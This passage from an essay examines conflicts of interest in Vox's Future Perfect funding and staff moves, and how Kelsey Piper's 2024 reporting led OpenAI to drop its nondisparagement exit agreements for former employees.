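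The Intercept, another recipient, was critical of Bankman-Fried but still mishandled the conflict of interest. On 11 November it published an article that mentioned his spending on an Oregon election but did not tell readers that his foundation had given The Intercept $500,000. It later called the omission a mistake.

There is more evidence that money affected the choice of subjects. The grant paid for one project, and Vox stopped work on it when it could no longer use the money. ProPublica, a much larger organisation, said it would pay for its pandemic reporting from other sources. A donor can therefore influence what a publication covers without changing the text of its articles.

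Matthews knew that funders could change the priorities of the groups they support. In his essay he cited the scholar Megan Ming Francis, who argues that in the early 20th century the Garland Fund pushed the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against lynching and towards school desegregation. He thought Black activists were still better off with the fund's money than without it.

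Defector's larger complaint was that such grants lead news organisations to see begging from the very rich as their best hope of survival. It wanted public funding and democratically controlled newsrooms instead. Matthews had already partly answered this complaint when writing about political campaigns. He argued that people can consistently refuse money from the rich, but must then accept that much of the work will not happen. For Future Perfect, that would probably have meant fewer articles on global poverty. Defector's staff own their site and fund it mainly through subscriptions, which is probably easier for a site about sport and culture than for one about microfinance.

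A shared outlook is the hardest influence to measure because it can shape coverage without a donor. In the same essay, Matthews wrote that his editor and most of the section's staff were not effective altruists. But they all chose their subjects by the movement's criteria, and writers who do that are likely to ask how effective altruism could be improved before they ask whether it is a good idea.

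Matthews's essay fits this pattern. Its headline blames the movement, and much of the text is harsh, but Matthews praises Open Philanthropy as a more professional organisation that the rest of the movement should copy, and he ends by urging effective altruists to stay committed to the movement. Defector called the essay "an arrogant defense of EA".

### Moves to Coefficient Giving

Three years later, Matthews went to work there. Roush (2025) reported in October, in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing*, that he was leaving Vox after 12 years. In December he started at the organization, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, where he works on grants from its Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*. His post is not in AI. Walsh joined him there in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer, Roush reported.

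Neither move contradicts what Piper said in 2019, because she was talking about donations, but both can raise the same doubt. A reporter who might one day want a job at a grantmaker has a reason to treat it kindly, even if it never funds the newsroom. Nothing suggests that this influenced Matthews's or Walsh's coverage, and Matthews's praise came long before his move. The moves also have an ordinary explanation, since journalism is shrinking and a grantmaker will naturally hire writers who already share its aims. Still, the section's founding writer and its former editor left for the same organisation within nine months, and it would be reasonable for Vox to tell readers when each began discussing a job.

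### Ties to AI companies

For a few months in 2022, two of Future Perfect's donors had stakes in Anthropic. McClave, whose BEMC Foundation was helping to pay for the section, had invested in the company, and Bankman-Fried led its $580 million funding round that year. At Bankman-Fried's trial, White reported, the accounting professor testified that at least $384 million of a $500 million investment in Anthropic had come from FTX's customers.

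Vox's owner had a more direct tie to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In May 2024 Vox Media signed a multi-year agreement that let OpenAI train its models on the publisher's archive, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Vox Media would also use OpenAI's technology in its products, including a gift-finding tool, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media*. Piper was reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements that same month.

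The journalists apparently had no part in the deal. Staff at New York magazine, then also owned by Vox Media, learned of it only after the company had signed, according to New York Magazine Union's *Statement*. The union objected to the secrecy, which also suggests that managers had not asked reporters for favorable coverage of the new business partner beforehand. Vox has since moved to a company Lupa Systems created in July 2026, and it is unclear whether the agreement transferred with it.

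Suspicion about such links has spread beyond Vox. In September 2026, Crozier (2026) wrote in a Washington Examiner investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Readers who distrust the source of the money may stop listening to those warnings, even though the links do not make them false.

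Disclosure is Vox's main protection against this. In its ethics guidelines as of July 2026, Vox (2026) promises to tell readers when it writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship". Read literally, that wording leaves out most of the cases above. Bankman-Fried's foundation is no longer a funder. McClave's link to Anthropic was his own investment, not Vox's. A licensing deal is neither a grant nor an investment, and the rule does not mention reporters discussing jobs with an organisation they cover.

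A broader clause covers other conflicts of interest, but only "when editorially appropriate", which leaves the decision to editors. Matthews's disclosure about McClave went further than the narrow rule requires. The guidelines also tell staff not to donate to causes that could compromise their coverage. Matthews wrote in 2022 that he had given tens of thousands of dollars to charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation the section often covers. It is unclear whether Vox would now allow such donations.

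## The 2024 reports on OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox published a report by Piper on the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The agreements barred them from ever criticising OpenAI, and those who refused to sign risked losing company equity they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI had apologised, changed its paperwork and released most of its former staff from the ban. None of Future Perfect's other AI coverage is known to have had such a direct effect, but other people were also putting pressure on the company.

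### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which gave them a right to some of its future profits. Like shares at other technology companies, the units vested over time, and employees considered vested units their own property. Because OpenAI was privately owned, employees could sell their units only when the company held a tender offer, in which it found buyers. One such sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

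Employees who left received a letter telling them to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In the release, they promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that they had made this promise, and in return they got only the units they had already earned.

In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Piper told Patrick McKenzie that companies quite often offer departing staff extra money for their silence. Highly paid AI researchers can afford to turn down severance pay, but it is much harder for them to give up millions of dollars they have already earned.

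In two cases that Piper described in her follow-up for Vox, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. After one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still have owned the units, but might never have been able to sell them.

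Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that a lawyer who drafts such contracts had told him that much of it was standard practice but that a seven-day deadline was unacceptable.

The secrecy clause helped the arrangement last because people who had signed could not warn their colleagues, who had little chance of learning the terms before they too resigned. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted in a message to staff that the threat to equity had been in the paperwork since 2019.

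### From Kokotajlo's refusal to the release

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it got closer to building AI that is generally smarter than humans. He told the company he would not sign its exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. He then discussed the cost in a thread in *simeon_c's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The equity he was giving up had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but was "a bit scared of media attention".

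In mid-May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned too. They led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. At first Leike wrote only "I resigned", and outsiders began to guess what the two men were not saying.

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), Piper offered OpenAI's exit agreement, which she had seen, as one explanation for the silence of former staff. She reported that Kokotajlo had given up a huge sum to avoid signing it. After Vox published the article, an OpenAI spokesperson told her the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

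The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about it. He added that his staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

Piper's second article, on 22 May, made it hard to believe that Altman hadn't known about the equity clauses. She had obtained the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, which gave OpenAI broad power to cancel vested units and to decide who could sell them. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023. Kwon, who had also apologised, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose the units. Chief executives sign many long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signatures don't prove he lied.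 But when Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

The claim that a correction was already under way is also doubtful. Mowshowitz pointed out that Piper had published exit documents dated 29 April that contained the old terms and were signed by OpenAI's chief operating officer. The company was therefore still using the old terms on that date, even if someone had begun rewriting them.

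That evening OpenAI said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The exception covered people whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise. Piper later said that these included Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. On 23 May the company wrote to tell former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

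### Limits of the release

Some of the letters said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreements. Mowshowitz doubted that this was legally binding, since a company can change its intentions. OpenAI also kept control of tender offers. It told Piper that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, but it had not let them sell the same amount. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) quotes a CNBC report that, in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

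Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the ban on criticism but not from the secrecy clause, which barred him from mentioning the ban. He had to ask for permission to tell anyone that he had been released. Few people announced that OpenAI had released them, so some forum users suspected that the company had quietly left out the most important former employees. Piper thought this was unlikely because she had spoken to about six former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that they had been freed. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements.

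It is less clear how much the agreements had silenced people. Beth Barnes, who signed one and now runs the evaluation group METR, said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, people mostly avoided criticising AI companies because they had promised to keep information confidential, the companies could make life harder for them or their colleagues, and they wanted to be seen as neutral researchers. The release removed none of these reasons. But Barnes had sold her equity the year before, and someone who still held millions of dollars in OpenAI equity might have felt differently.

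### Would it have happened without Piper?

There is strong evidence that her reporting caused the release. Bloomberg traced employees' complaints to the Vox report, and Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had changed course only "under public pressure". Piper had also given the company a chance to fix the problem quietly. She told McKenzie that before publishing, she emailed OpenAI what she knew about the threat to equity and got no reply.

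Much of the pressure seems to have come from inside OpenAI. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" there after her first article. One employee who resigned a few weeks later wrote to colleagues that the news had left them "shocked and angered". OpenAI's employees had their own equity at stake and would one day leave the company. Altman needed them to build his products, so their anger was harder to ignore than that of Vox readers.

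But some of the story was public before Piper published. Users of LessWrong had noticed that former employees kept refusing to say whether they had signed anything. One user correctly concluded in *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA* that there must be an agreement with a secrecy clause, probably tied to equity. Kokotajlo had said what his refusal to sign cost him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, later said that he had also refused, giving up equity worth close to $1 million. So more than one person was free to tell a reporter about the agreements.

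Other journalists were also paying close attention to OpenAI. That month, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had failed to give the superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The actor Scarlett Johansson had accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, and the resignations of Sutskever and Leike were major news. By mid-July, the Washington Post had obtained a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, complaining about the company's agreements.

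If the Post would have broken the story then, Piper brought it forward by about eight weeks. That is probably an underestimate, because her reports and the release may have encouraged the whistleblowers to come forward. The estimate also treats her two articles as one. Another reporter could fairly easily have written the first, using Kokotajlo's account and a copy of the agreement. The second required hundreds of pages of leaked documents and emails, and Altman's apology might well have ended the matter if she hadn't published it. After the first article, Altman told worried former employees to get in touch, but after the second, OpenAI contacted them itself and released them from the ban.

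### How she got the story

Piper's account suggests that her interest in AI risk helped her reporting. She had covered OpenAI since 2018 and told McKenzie that many other journalists dismissed its talk of transforming the world as ordinary company hype. She took it seriously, so she examined the company more closely. She had interviewed Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in 2019. Years before she learned of the threat to people's equity, she had heard rumours that OpenAI made them sign restrictive agreements.

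She has not said how her sources found her. The user simeon_c thought the LessWrong thread might have prompted her reporting and asked her to confirm or deny it. This is plausible, since she knew that community well, but nobody has shown it. She did describe her sources' skill. When OpenAI suggested a phone call, the most useful ones insisted on discussing their objections by email, which gave them written proof of what the company was doing. She could not have written the second article without these sources.

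Former employees had good reason to choose her, because they were risking a great deal of money and she already understood why people who worried about AI safety might leave OpenAI. Her closeness to the people she covered probably helped her get information that embarrassed someone powerful, as with the messages Bankman-Fried had sent her. It may also have made her more sympathetic to her sources than another reporter would have been. But her main claims rested on documents that readers could check, and Vox published the reports in the same month that its owner signed a deal with OpenAI.

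### What followed

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies not to enforce bans on risk-related criticism or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to report dangers to a company's board and to regulators, and for protection for people who shared confidential information publicly after other channels had failed. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously.

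The letter does not mention Vox, but it is fairly closely connected to Vox's reporting. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, released a statement the same day that referred readers to the documents in Piper's article. Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, had been bound by an exit agreement until shortly before the letter. He might have signed anyway, but his release from the agreement made signing safer.

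The links to later events are weaker. The Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024) describes the complaint to the SEC about whether OpenAI had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. In August, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman asking whether the company had removed the restrictions. Grassley (2024) cited the SEC complaint, the open letter and two Washington Post articles, but not Vox. He had also been campaigning against such agreements for more than ten years.

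Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. That September, California passed SB 53, which bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, much as the open letter had asked. Piper's reporting may have helped bring the subject to legislators' attention, but many other people had also done so by then.

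Sceptics can also question how much the public learned once former employees were free to talk. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter complained that the scandal was mostly about the agreements themselves, and estimated that it drew at least ten times as much interest as anything former staff revealed later. Another reader mentioned the 12 former employees who filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Filing it would have been much riskier under the old agreement. Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the "AI 2027" forecast, is a poor example of the benefits of releasing staff from the agreements because he had never given up his right to speak.

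### Lessons for donors and would-be reporters

Before Piper published, simeon_c had suggested raising money to repay Kokotajlo for some of what he had lost, so that others would be more willing to refuse. Another user thought paying for a lawsuit would be better, since a ruling against OpenAI would protect everyone who left. In the end, Kokotajlo kept his equity and most former employees got their release without a court case, which would have taken longer than the journalism did and probably cost much more.

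The cost-effectiveness of this reporting is hard to estimate. At the salary Vox Media offered its fellows in 2026, paying one reporter for the five and a half years before the scoop would cost about $410,000. Piper wrote about many other subjects in that time, so it would be unfair to count the whole sum against one story. But a donor choosing a reporter in 2018 could not have known that this one would find such a story, and should also count the cost of reporters who never do.

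The story was also unusual because it concerned pay. Piper thought it would not have "caught fire" if OpenAI had threatened anything other than vested equity, and technology workers were angry about it whether or not they believed in AI risk. Few problems at AI companies are recorded in signed documents and have a remedy that the chief executive can order in a day. So the episode is a better argument for investigative reporting on AI companies than for more articles explaining why AI is dangerous.

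The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends journalism mainly to people with an unusual talent for it, and Piper's success fits that advice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism takes a broader approach, training reporters and paying for them to work in many newsrooms. That makes sense if important scoops are rare and hard to predict, although a new reporter will not have the contacts that Piper had built since 2018. Tarbell's funders have included Open Philanthropy, whose money Piper had said Future Perfect would probably refuse.

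Piper left Vox in 2025 for The Argument, a new magazine founded by the journalist Jerusalem Demsas. Her sources trusted her personally, so it is easier for them to follow her to another publication than for Vox to replace her.
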